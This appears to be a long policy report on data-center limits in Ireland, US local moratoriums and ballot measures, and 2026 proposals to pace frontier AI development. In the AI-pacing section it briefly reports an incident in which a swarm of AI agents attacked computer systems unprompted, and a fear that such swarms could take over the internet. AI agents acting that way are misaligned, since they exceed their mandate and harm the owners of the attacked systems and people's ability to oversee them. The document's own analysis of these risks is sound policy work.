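Electricity consumption by Irish data centers grew by about 22 percent a year from 2015 to 2021. It then grew by 26 percent a year in the first two years of the new rules, and by 10 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. The limit would have looked ineffective in 2023 because developers had not yet reached it.

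If growth had stayed at 22 percent after 2023, data centers would have used about 9,400 gigawatt-hours in 2025 instead of 7,663. The industry was therefore about a year behind its old path. The limit may not explain all of the slowdown, since fast growth is harder to sustain from a larger base. But the AI boom might have pushed growth above 22 percent if Dublin had stayed open to new data centers.

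Ireland noticeably slowed the growth of its own data centers but had little effect on growth worldwide. The missing consumption equals an average draw of about 195 megawatts. If developers built four-fifths of that in other countries, the worldwide loss was about 40 megawatts. Even if they built none of it elsewhere, 195 megawatts is less than the capacity SemiAnalysis expects the world to add in an average two days of 2027.

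Some projects moved to other parts of Ireland. The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026) reports that one American firm chose County Mayo, on the west coast, because grid capacity was short around Dublin. The firm lost its planning permission in September 2026 over climate concerns. By contrast, the High Court dismissed a challenge to the permission for a six-building site near Ennis, in County Clare, where the developers plan to build a 120-megawatt gas-fired power plant beside the data center, according to William Fry.

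### The industry's case and the grid operator's

Data center companies argue that Ireland lost investment because of the delays. In The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (October 2026), a lobbyist says that slow grid connections deter developers and that the government could solve the problem with the "stroke of a pen." The slower growth since 2023 fits this complaint. But the investment Ireland lost may have gone to another country, and a lobbyist has good reason to exaggerate the loss.

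The grid operator, EirGrid, bases its case on the risk of shortages. EirGrid (2026) measures that risk by the number of hours a year in which it expects supply to fall short of demand. It expects Ireland to exceed the three hours allowed by the national standard from 2026 to 2028, and regards temporary emergency generators as critical during those years. Under more difficult conditions, the country would still need about 200 extra megawatts in 2029 and more than 400 by 2034.

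The closure of old power stations contributed to the shortage, but data centers account for about three-quarters of the growth in metered consumption since 2015. All other customers together used only 8 percent more in 2025 than ten years earlier. A new round of connections in 2021 would have added to demand just as the shortage was getting worse, so the operator's case for some limit is strong. The case for keeping the limit for four years is weaker, because developers who brought their own generators could have eased the shortage.

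### The terms of December 2025

The CRU based the policy it adopted in December 2025 on that argument. A new data center must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, equal to the most power it may draw from the grid, and must sell into the wholesale market so that other customers can use the power too. It must also match at least 80 percent of its yearly consumption with new renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland. The CRU gives developers six years to get those projects running and excludes any that already receive state support.

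For a 100-megawatt site running at 80 percent of capacity, this would mean 100 megawatts of generators or batteries and about 560 gigawatt-hours of renewable power a year. Wind farms with a total capacity of about 210 megawatts could supply that power if they produced 30 percent of their maximum on average. If the site ran on gas until then, it would emit about 280,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, at the rate Bonserio and Daly use for an efficient plant.

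O'Neill and Loughrey, in *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, call the policy a reset of the bargain between the digital economy and the electricity system. The electricity industry's association says it moves part of the responsibility for secure supply from central planners to individual users (EAI, 2026). Unlike the utilities under California's waste law, developers with enough money can meet these terms themselves.

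The policy differs from Singapore's mainly in having no cap. An industry survey cited by the CRU suggested the policy could bring another 5.8 gigawatts of data centers over about 15 years, almost as much as the country's record demand. Bonserio and Daly calculate that data centers would then use 38 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2030 and 55 percent in 2040, compared with about a quarter under existing contracts. Companies tend to announce more than they build, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. A parliamentary committee heard a lower projection of about 35 percent by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026).

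Existing contracts will keep consumption rising in the meantime. EirGrid expected them to raise data centers' share of electricity demand to 31 percent by 2034. It also forecast that data centers would use 9.4 terawatt-hours in 2025, but the CSO measured 7.7, so the contracted growth may arrive later than planned. No site approved under the new terms has had time to affect the statistics, and Ireland's growth after the limit is still unknown.

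Requiring developers to bring generators has shifted some of the pressure from the electricity grid to the gas network. The CRU found that 17 planned data centers would need as much gas as 2.6 million homes, more homes than Ireland has, and warned that gas could run short in extreme cold. The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026) describes one response, which is to offer cheaper gas to data centers that accept possible interruptions.

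Three environmental groups are asking the High Court to overturn the policy. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026) argues that the policy breaks Irish and European law and would tie the country to fossil gas for years. Bonserio and Daly make a related objection to the renewable requirement. They argue that new wind farms cut emissions only if they replace fossil fuels, and that those built to meet the requirement would mostly supply new demand.

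The hearing began in November 2026. The CRU's lawyers replied that its main duty is to keep the supply secure and that it had not breached climate law, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). If the court strikes the policy down, the 2021 rules could apply to developers again.

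## The American dispute over AI data centers, 2024–2026

In Ireland one regulator sets the terms on which data centers connect to the grid. American developers deal with thousands of towns and counties, as well as state governments and utilities, any of which may be able to hold up a project. Few of them did so until 2026. Local governments passed 8 data center moratoriums in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026, according to a survey charted in Davis and Olson (2026), *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*.

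### What residents object to

In March 2026 Gallup found that 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area, and 48 percent were strongly opposed. Opponents most often cited water and energy use, followed by quality of life, utility bills and pollution, especially noise, according to *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026). An earlier survey, cited in Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that most Americans supported data centers in general but were skeptical of projects in their own communities.

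A data center can raise its neighbors' power bills even if it pays its own. Suppose a utility builds $500 million of new lines for a data center and recovers $50 million a year from its customers. If the data center uses 20 percent of the utility's power and regulators divide the cost in proportion to use, it pays $10 million a year, and the 800,000 other customers pay $50 each. If regulators charge the data center for all the new lines, the other customers pay nothing extra unless the data center closes before it has finished paying.

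Water use depends on the cooling system. Data centers can use up to 5 million gallons a day, according to Keystone Newsroom. Closed-loop systems reuse the same water, and air-cooled equipment needs very little, but both tend to use more electricity. Developers who choose them to address complaints about water may therefore add to complaints about power use.

Noise comes mainly from cooling equipment and backup generators. Frederick County, Maryland, negotiated a limit of 55 decibels at the edge of one site, where the zoning would have allowed 70, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments. People hear a 10-decibel drop as roughly half as loud, so a site at the lower limit would sound about a third as loud as one at 70.

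Secrecy angers people who might otherwise accept a project. Officials often negotiate under nondisclosure agreements, as the Federation of American Scientists' *What's with all the secret data center agreements?* (2026) describes. When documents are released, companies or officials may have blacked out what residents most want to read. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* lists redactions covering energy needs, water use and the division of costs.

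Some people object to AI itself, for example because they expect it to take jobs. Zoning gives them few grounds for that objection, since a council can regulate a building's noise more easily than what its computers do. They therefore have a reason to argue about noise and water instead, which makes it hard to estimate how many of them there are. Local officials told the Federation of American Scientists that specific complaints had broadened within a year into opposition to data centers in general. A quieter cooling system may satisfy a neighbor who can't sleep, but not someone who wants no data centers at all.

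### Pauses

By early November 2026, researchers at a lab affiliated with the University of Virginia had reviewed more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states. Hunter reports that they counted 73 passed in June, 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September. The survey that Davis and Olson chart shows 173 for June, more than twice as many, perhaps because the lab counts only the moratoriums it has reviewed. The most common length is one year, but local governments have extended at least 25. Several California cities began with 45-day emergency moratoriums and then extended them by months or years.

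Many places paused data center construction before anyone had proposed any. Officials in places including Oshkosh, Wisconsin, and Broken Arrow, Oklahoma, said they wanted to write standards before a developer arrived. Such a pause doesn't delay any current project, but it may improve a town's bargaining position later.

State action can affect far more construction than local action can. On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a pause on environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, the country's first statewide moratorium. Developers refused by a town could no longer move such a project to the next county, though they could still move it to another state. Maine had earlier come within one House vote of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch, but the governor vetoed the bill.

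Texas slowed projects without declaring a moratorium. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects seeking to connect to the state's grid, and Davis and Olson say the audit is adding months of delay. Because Texas is one of the largest markets, a delay of a few months there could hold up more capacity than a year's pause in dozens of small towns.

### Who pays for the grid

In March 2026 large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need. The pledge addresses complaints about rising electricity bills, but a household whose bill rises anyway cannot enforce it.

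States can turn the same promise into law. That month South Dakota's governor signed two bills requiring large data centers to cover infrastructure costs, according to Data Center Watch. The Federation of American Scientists examined 12 state bills and orders and found that most dealt with who pays for power, water and the grid. Some put data centers in a separate class of utility customer so regulators can charge them for the costs they cause. Like the railroad rate laws, such rules do not cap how much anyone may build.

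Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro announced an order requiring developers to provide information on energy costs, community engagement, jobs and environmental protection to qualify for certain state tax incentives. Developers that reject these terms can still build without the incentives.

### Letting voters decide

In June 2026, Monterey Park, California, became the first American city to ban data centers by public vote, with 86 percent in favor. Only another ballot measure can overturn the ban, so a future city council cannot lift it in exchange for a fee (GovTech, *These SoCal Residents Are Nation’s First to Ban Data Centers*, 2026).

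On November 3, voters in ten states decided 47 measures on data centers. They approved 33 of the 34 that would restrict data centers and rejected all 13 that would help them. The favorable measures won an average of 20.2 percent of the vote. Campaigners are more likely to force a vote where opposition is already strong, so these places were not a random sample. But a small difference in opinion could not explain such lopsided results.

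Some of the measures left room for a deal. Voters in Perry, Ohio, required developers to provide financial guarantees in return for tax incentives. In Janesville, Wisconsin, residents must now approve any project worth more than $450 million at a former General Motors site. Officials there can credibly tell a developer that residents will reject a weak offer. Putnam saw this advantage in a small win-set, the range of agreements that constituents would approve. But the developer can no longer be sure that residents will approve an agreement it reaches with the city.

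Courts can block referendums on data centers. In Frederick County, Maryland, residents sought a referendum to cancel a 2,614-acre zone that the county council had approved for data centers. The state's supreme court blocked the vote, partly on the ground that zoning ordinances are not subject to referendums.

### The federal response

President Trump wants data centers built quickly. In July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to speed up reviews of projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. On December 3, 2026, he signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which streamlines federal permits for infrastructure. Hunter points out that data centers usually need no federal permit, so the law helps power plants more than data centers and leaves most decisions about data centers to state and local governments.

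Trump has also tried persuasion. In August he wrote that communities opposing data centers would "end up being backwards and poor." *Let data reign* (Basu, 2026) describes a wider campaign by the president and AI investors. The November results suggest that the campaign had not won over the communities that voted.

The prediction that a national government will remove local vetoes over a strategic technology has therefore not come true so far, even with China as a close rival. One reason may be that the restrictions are popular. Another is that the states hold the power to zone land and delegate it to towns and counties.

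A state legislature could pre-empt a town much more easily than Congress could, because the state delegated the town's power and can take it back. None of the 12 state measures in the Federation of American Scientists' incomplete sample does this, according to the Federation's descriptions. Some local governments have given up part of their power themselves, by contract.

### What towns and developers trade

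The federation compared ten agreements between developers and local governments, most of which it obtained through public records requests. Only the one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, is formally called a community benefits agreement. Parts of the St. Louis deal may still be under negotiation. The next table gives the main financial terms of six of the agreements.

| Place | Payments to the community | Local tax relief for the developer |
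|---|---|---|
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million over the project's life | 70% rebate for 20 years, worth about $529 million |
| Festus, Missouri | $40 million over ten years, plus $5 million for a fire station | No tax on equipment for 5 years, reduced tax for 20 more |
| El Paso, Texas | None listed | 80% city rebate; city and county relief worth about $110 million in the first phase |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million | None |
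| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million | None |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | None |

In Cedar Rapids the tax rebate is worth about 29 times the community fund. The city could still come out ahead, because the project might generate up to $1 billion in property taxes, of which about $470 million would remain after the rebate. That depends on whether the developer would have built there without the rebate, which the developer knows but the city has to guess. The rebate brought in new revenue if the developer would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but the city gave up $529 million for nothing if the developer would have built there anyway.

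Six of the ten agreements include tax relief, as the bargaining model predicts when towns compete for a project. Lancaster and St. Louis show that a city can refuse tax breaks and still get a developer to sign.

The payments are often tiny compared with the project. In Warrenton, Missouri, the developer would pay about $79 million to the city and local services, most of it over 15 years, while the city would issue $85 billion in bonds under an arrangement that takes the equipment off the tax rolls. The payments equal less than a tenth of 1 percent of the bond amount, far too little to make a developer abandon a profitable project. The Federation of American Scientists divides the $85 billion among the town's 8,429 residents and gets about $10 million each, but that figure is misleading because the company normally covers such bonds through its lease payments.

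### What a town can enforce

Nine of the ten agreements cover taxes, but only six cover water and five cover noise. The wording also varies in strength. In Marysville, Ohio, the developer only has to cooperate on road problems in a "commercially reasonable" manner. But if its data center shuts for more than a year, the city can recover up to three years of forgone taxes, secured by a claim on the property. In Pima County, Arizona, the developer decides whether to make the projected community payments, and a dispute over its renewable energy promise goes to nonbinding mediation.

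The federation's own descriptions of the contracts contradict its conclusion that none contains binding job requirements. El Paso can reduce its tax rebates if the developer employs fewer than 50 people. Warrenton's developer must pay more if it does not create 70 jobs with an average wage of at least $100,000, and St. Louis can collect damages if hiring falls short.

Some contracts restrict the government more tightly than the developer. In DeKalb, Illinois, later ordinances will not apply to the project unless the developer accepts them. Frederick County automatically breaches its contract if it takes any action that reduces what the developer can build, and the developer's deadlines are then suspended. If residents elect a new council to impose stricter rules, it may be unable to do so because the previous council signed away that power.

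Secrecy also weakens towns in negotiations, because a company that has negotiated in several towns knows what each accepted, while a town negotiating for the first time may have no other deal to compare the offer with. In August 2026 the Federation of American Scientists knew of only one fully executed data center agreement that had been posted publicly. DeKalb must let the developer review public records requests and redact the documents. Nearly every local official the federation interviewed had wondered how other places had handled the same problem, and most relied on informal calls to find out.

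### The Lancaster contract

The Lancaster agreement covers three data center buildings on two campuses of about 75 acres each. The developer, Chirisa Technology Parks, expects each campus to employ about 150 people. The November draft of the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025) sets terms that would last 20 years.

The developer would pay $10 million into an economic development fund and $10 million into the city's clean energy fund, both tied to the two buildings on the eastern campus. For each building, it would pay half when it gets the construction loan and half within 30 days of opening. A bank guarantees the money through a letter of credit, so the city can collect even if the developer refuses to pay. The payments come to about $19 per square foot of the eastern buildings, compared with $30 in St. Louis. The figure falls below $10 if the western building is included,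 for which the developer owes nothing to either fund on this schedule.

The clean energy promise requires all the electricity to come from clean sources, but the developer can meet this requirement by buying certificates from wind or solar farms anywhere in the country. A ten-year contract satisfies the requirement for all 20 years.

The contract also lets the developer miss the clean-power target by paying the city. If an eastern building has contracts for only 80 percent clean power, its owner makes a one-time payment of $2.5 million. At 60 percent, the payment is $5 million. A building that uses 100 megawatts on average and stays at 80 percent would leave about 1.75 million megawatt-hours uncovered over ten years, so the payment works out to $1.43 per megawatt-hour. If certificates cost more than that, the owner saves money by paying the city instead.

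The water limit is firmer than the clean energy clause because the developer cannot pay to exceed it. Each campus may use up to 20,000 gallons of city water a day. The City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* compares this with the 100,000 to 125,000 gallons that the previous user consumed.

Before construction, engineers measure the noise at nearby homes and parks during the quietest hour, and the data centers may not exceed that level. The Federation of American Scientists criticizes the lack of a fixed decibel limit, but a limit based on a quiet street's background noise could be stricter, and the measurements will give it a decibel value. The larger weakness is that, after the first tests, the city can demand a new one in response to a complaint only once every two years.

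If the developer breaks a promise that does not involve money, it has 30 days to fix the problem, or 60 in some cases. The city can then ask a court to order compliance, which could include shutting the data center down, according to the city's summary. Residents cannot sue under the contract because it rules out enforcement by third parties, so a family kept awake by the fans would have to persuade the city to act.

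The city had given up much of its bargaining power before it negotiated. In February 2025 its zoning officer advised that existing rules allowed the data centers, and demolition began that summer. An opponent told Keystone Newsroom that officials had quietly classified the buildings as warehouses, which spared them further scrutiny.

Lancaster could still offer the developer certainty about zoning. The city was writing new rules for data centers, and the contract exempts the project from them, although the developer must submit plans for the western campus within two years for that campus to qualify. This protection gave the developer a reason to pay even though the city could no longer easily refuse the eastern buildings. The developer also limited its risk, because apart from $250,000 for planning, it owes nothing for a campus until it has final permits and a construction loan and has started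 building.

AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* argues that community benefits agreements are inferior to legislation because each covers only one project. Lancaster's experience supports this, since a noise rule passed before the developer arrived would have applied to every data center without the city having to give anything in return. A contract can still add things that an ordinance generally cannot, such as a $20 million payment. *Cities have leverage over data center developers, experts say* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes city advisers at a National League of Cities meeting who recommended using zoning changes and enforceable agreements together.

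### Whether building slowed

Data Center Watch counted 75 blocked or delayed projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026 and 45, worth $68 billion, in the second, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Yet Davis and Olson report that builders have reached an advanced stage on nearly half of the 50 gigawatts or more that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027, and that developers have signed $1 trillion in leases.

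The totals for blocked and delayed projects combine very different events. Data Center Watch counts a project as delayed if opposition disrupts its schedule while the developer is still seeking approval, and as blocked if officials reject it or the developer withdraws it. If the developer then proposes a similar project nearby, the group counts it separately and still lists the first as blocked.

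This rule made a large difference in the group's first report, which covered about two years to March 2025 and found $18 billion of blocked projects. One withdrawn proposal near Phoenix accounted for $14 billion. Three months later its developer, Tract, announced a similar project in the same area with the mayor's support. Another developer withdrew a $500 million project near Richmond, Virginia, then proposed one on the same site with a third of the floor area. Projects that returned in some form made up about four-fifths of the $18 billion.

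The quarterly figures of $130 billion and $68 billion also cannot be added to get a reliable total for the half-year, because a project stuck in court from January to June may be counted in both.

Counts of cancellations avoid some of this confusion. According to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026), the news site Heatmap found that local opposition ended 2 projects in 2023, 6 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The 25 projects had a combined capacity of 4.7 gigawatts, according to Energy Central's *Local Pushback, Canceled Data Centers Surged in 2025*. The research firm Relae counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 a year earlier. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) divides the 16 into 7 formal denials, 4 zoning bans and 5 withdrawals by developers.

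If cancellations continued at 16 a quarter and the projects were as large as those in 2025, the industry would lose roughly 12 gigawatts of proposals a year. That is nearly three months of building at 50 gigawatts of new capacity a year. If developers built four-fifths of the lost capacity elsewhere, the loss would be about two and a half weeks. Both estimates of lost time are probably too high, because developers would never have finished some of the projects.

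New York's order had a smaller effect. SemiAnalysis estimates that the order delayed nearly 1 gigawatt of capacity, which is about what it forecasts the industry will add each week in 2027. The effect within New York could still be large, as it was in Ireland.

Goldman Sachs forecasts that 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity will arrive on time. Patrizio (2026) gives a similar warning for that year in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*. Shortages of power and equipment cause some of the delays, and Data Center Watch itself cautions against blaming delays on opposition alone.

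The causes can also reinforce each other. A developer who cannot get a grid connection may plan a gas plant on the site, giving neighbors something else to oppose. Oracle's $165 billion New Mexico project ran into both kinds of trouble, and Davis and Olson report that the company has since taken steps to protect itself from the cost of delay.

### Moving projects, buying time or slowing AI

Critics say that moratoriums only move data centers. Tract's return to the Phoenix area is good evidence for this, since the developer announced a similar project after only three months. The United States also has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so even 500 local pauses would cover little more than 1 percent of them. But most of those places lack the power lines or land that a large data center needs, whereas the paused areas include sites for the roughly 21 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis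 audited. Moving projects will become harder if more of the suitable places close, or if whole states follow New York. In November some leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium, which would prevent developers from moving projects elsewhere in the country.

Supporters say a pause gives officials time to write rules. Of the 42 local measures the Federation of American Scientists reviewed, 14 were moratoriums and 23 were zoning ordinances, some of which followed an expired moratorium. These ordinances commonly defined data centers in law for the first time, confined them to industrial areas or required a public hearing for each one. Waiting can hurt a city, as it did in Lancaster, which had to exempt a project from rules it had not finished writing.

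A pause helps only if officials use the time. One official advised others to spend it studying the energy supply, which also affects water, air quality and bills. The extensions suggest that some governments could not finish in time, or did not want to. Many pauses will expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027, when it will be clearer how many places have replaced them with rules.

The claim that opposition will slow AI has prominent supporters. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, call the backlash "the new existential threat to AI." The best evidence for this claim is TechSpot's report that the projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter amounted to more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period.

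The forecast for 2027 is consistent with this. Most of the sites due to open that year had their land and permits before the moratoriums peaked in the summer of 2026, and most of the projects that opponents stopped in 2026 would have opened after 2027. Ireland's limits took about two years to show in its figures. If American opposition works with a similar lag, it should first reduce construction starts and then reduce new capacity in 2028 or 2029.

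*U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*, by Industrial Info Resources, a firm that tracks building projects, found that construction starts had not fallen. Financing also remained available for very large sites. In Ohio, campaigners tried to ban data centers drawing more than 25 megawatts but conceded in June 2026 that their proposal would miss the ballot. Two months later Nvidia, the chipmaker, agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in payments for a single campus there, which OpenAI will lease. *Data Centers Are Becoming A Big Problem For Big Tech—And Trump* (Kuo, 2026) reports that the plans include 9.2 gigawatts of new gas-fired power. That is nearly twice the capacity of all the data centers that local opposition canceled in 2025, though the campus has not been built either.

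## Proposals to slow the development of frontier AI

Limits on data centers affect AI research only indirectly, because a company short of computing power can still choose how to divide it between its researchers and its customers. In 2026, forecasters, company heads and members of Congress proposed direct limits on research into frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time.

Supporters of these proposals worry mainly about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better models, which help build even better ones. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

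In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this acceleration as one reason for slowing down. His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed an open letter about pacing AI development.

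Supporters use *pacing* to mean slowing AI development without stopping it. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what this would involve, so opponents attack ideas that supporters don't hold and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. Four mechanisms give the term a definite meaning.

### Delaying a training run

To make a model, a company first *pretrains* it on an enormous amount of data. This sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The company then trains the model further, tests it, uses it internally and usually sells access to it. Delaying pretraining delays all the later steps for that model.

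In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's *alignment*, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety work fell short. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others.

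The delay is a voluntary pledge, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by making it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward.

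The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, expects the delay to achieve very little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median forecast that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though the project thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The figure is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but kept doing research. Its researchers can spend the six weeks improving their methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The new model will arrive later, but it should be better than one whose training began in November. The main loss is that researchers must work for six more weeks with the old model's help instead of the new one's. If the new model would make research 5 percent faster, an invented number, they would lose about two days of progress by going without it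 for 42 days.

### Waiting before a model can improve the next one

A *waiting period* lets a company train a new model on schedule but restricts what it does with the model afterward. Amodei proposes a law that would bar a company, for 60 to 90 days after it trains a significantly more capable model, from using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. In the meantime, Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models, though its safety and security teams can use a new model immediately.

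Lifland forecasts that a 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

A 14-day wait slows development more than a six-week training delay because it applies to every new model. Each wait also sets research back further as AI does more of the work. If a new model would make research 5 percent faster, a 14-day wait sets research back by less than a day, but if the model would double the speed of research, the same wait sets it back by a week.

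In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model separately and got similar results. In their runs, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at almost everything) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They explain that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

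Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches the same conclusion with simpler arithmetic. If six more generations of models remain before people lose control of AI, waiting 14 days for each adds only 84 days. This estimate is generous because it assumes, for the sake of argument, that no progress happens during the waits.

### Capping computing power for research

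A third approach limits how much of its computing power a company may spend on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the following procedure:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it and how much chip time it used.
2. It separates research that makes models more capable from other work, such as serving customers and safety research.
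3. It publishes the share of computing power that goes to each.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.
5. The company moves computing power away from capability research until that share is below the cap.

One proposal would cap the share of computing power that an AI company can spend on capability research. In its example, a company spends 64 percent on this research and 19 percent on customers. The proposal's rough estimate is that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before an *intelligence explosion*, a burst of very fast progress driven by AI itself. The company could give the freed computing power to customers, so the cap would not require anyone to build fewer data centers.

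The cap would be hard to enforce because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean would count any such work toward the cap, but a company could still mislabel its research or run it on somebody else's computers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the fuller version on the proposal's website, concedes that the basic procedure could not withstand strong pressure to cheat. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points, a company that reports 15 percent might be using 21 percent.

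An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), suggests that companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. To avoid making auditors decide what counts as safety research, it would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company would then gain little by labeling valuable capability research as safety research.

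Two of the project's researchers, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), find in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that a cap on R&D compute slows research immediately, while a waiting period before deployment does more in the long run. They would ideally combine the two.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to suggest that delay may not be the main benefit of these proposals. A company can shift computing power from customers to safety research without delaying new capabilities. In the model's baseline, doing this early cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. But the model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability,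 so the result provides little evidence about a long pause. The result also depends on how much extra computing power improves safety, which is very uncertain.

### Approval that depends on a safety case

A *safety case* is a company's documented argument that its model is safe enough to use. Outside auditors examine it, and if they find it unconvincing, the company must stop until it has dealt with their objections. Amodei supports a related rule that would block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

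Requiring approval is attractive because it slows a company only when its models look dangerous. The company can also meet the condition through its own work, as Swedish reactor owners did with their waste plans.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to say yes, and they might officially approve dangerous models. Westover also points out that thieves could steal a model, or the methods for making it, before the company asked for permission to use it.

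Without convincing safety cases, strict auditors would refuse every dangerous model, and requiring their approval would amount to a ban. The outcome therefore depends on who the auditors are and what they must do when they are unsure.

Lifland and colleagues think a version of this approach would be best if governments could run it well. Auditors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap that risk, perhaps at 1 percent a month. Even under that cap, a company that stayed at the limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11 percent.

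### How far to trust the forecasts

The AI Futures Project's estimates are easiest to compare side by side.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
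| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15 percent cap on research computing | Intelligence explosion | about 1 year |

Lifland assumes that the rule requiring a 60 to 90 day wait takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He calls this generous, and a real law would probably have gaps. The figures for the training delay and the waits are medians, and Lifland says the possible results for the longer wait vary widely.

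The project's forecasts of when AI will reach each milestone have also changed a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. In an AI Futures Project update a few months later, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. When a forecast can shift by more than a year, an estimate of two to three days seems much too precise.

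The estimated delays may still be more reliable than the dates. Each delay is the difference between forecasts with and without the measure, so an error that affects both forecasts partly cancels out. But an error about how much AI speeds up research would not cancel out. In the earlier example, if the new model made research 50 percent faster instead of 5, going without it for six weeks would delay research by two weeks.

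### Whether the American lead is long enough

Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Westover puts the lead at several months. If China kept its pace while American companies waited 60 to 90 days with each new model, the resulting delay of 3.5 to 5 months would eliminate about 30 to 80 percent of the lead Amodei describes, and a one-year delay would eliminate all of it.

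Lifland and colleagues argue, however, that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China. Chinese companies improve their models partly by training them on the answers of American ones, a method known as *distillation*, and may also steal American research. If half of a five-month delay carried over to China, the American lead would shrink by only two and a half months.

Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first, AI promises great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. The waiting period he proposes fits within his estimate of the lead over China, but the extra year or two he hoped for in September fits only if the lead grows or China slows down too. He supports talks with China and tighter controls on chip exports, which could extend the lead or slow China down, but his plan then depends on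 China almost as much as a pause does.

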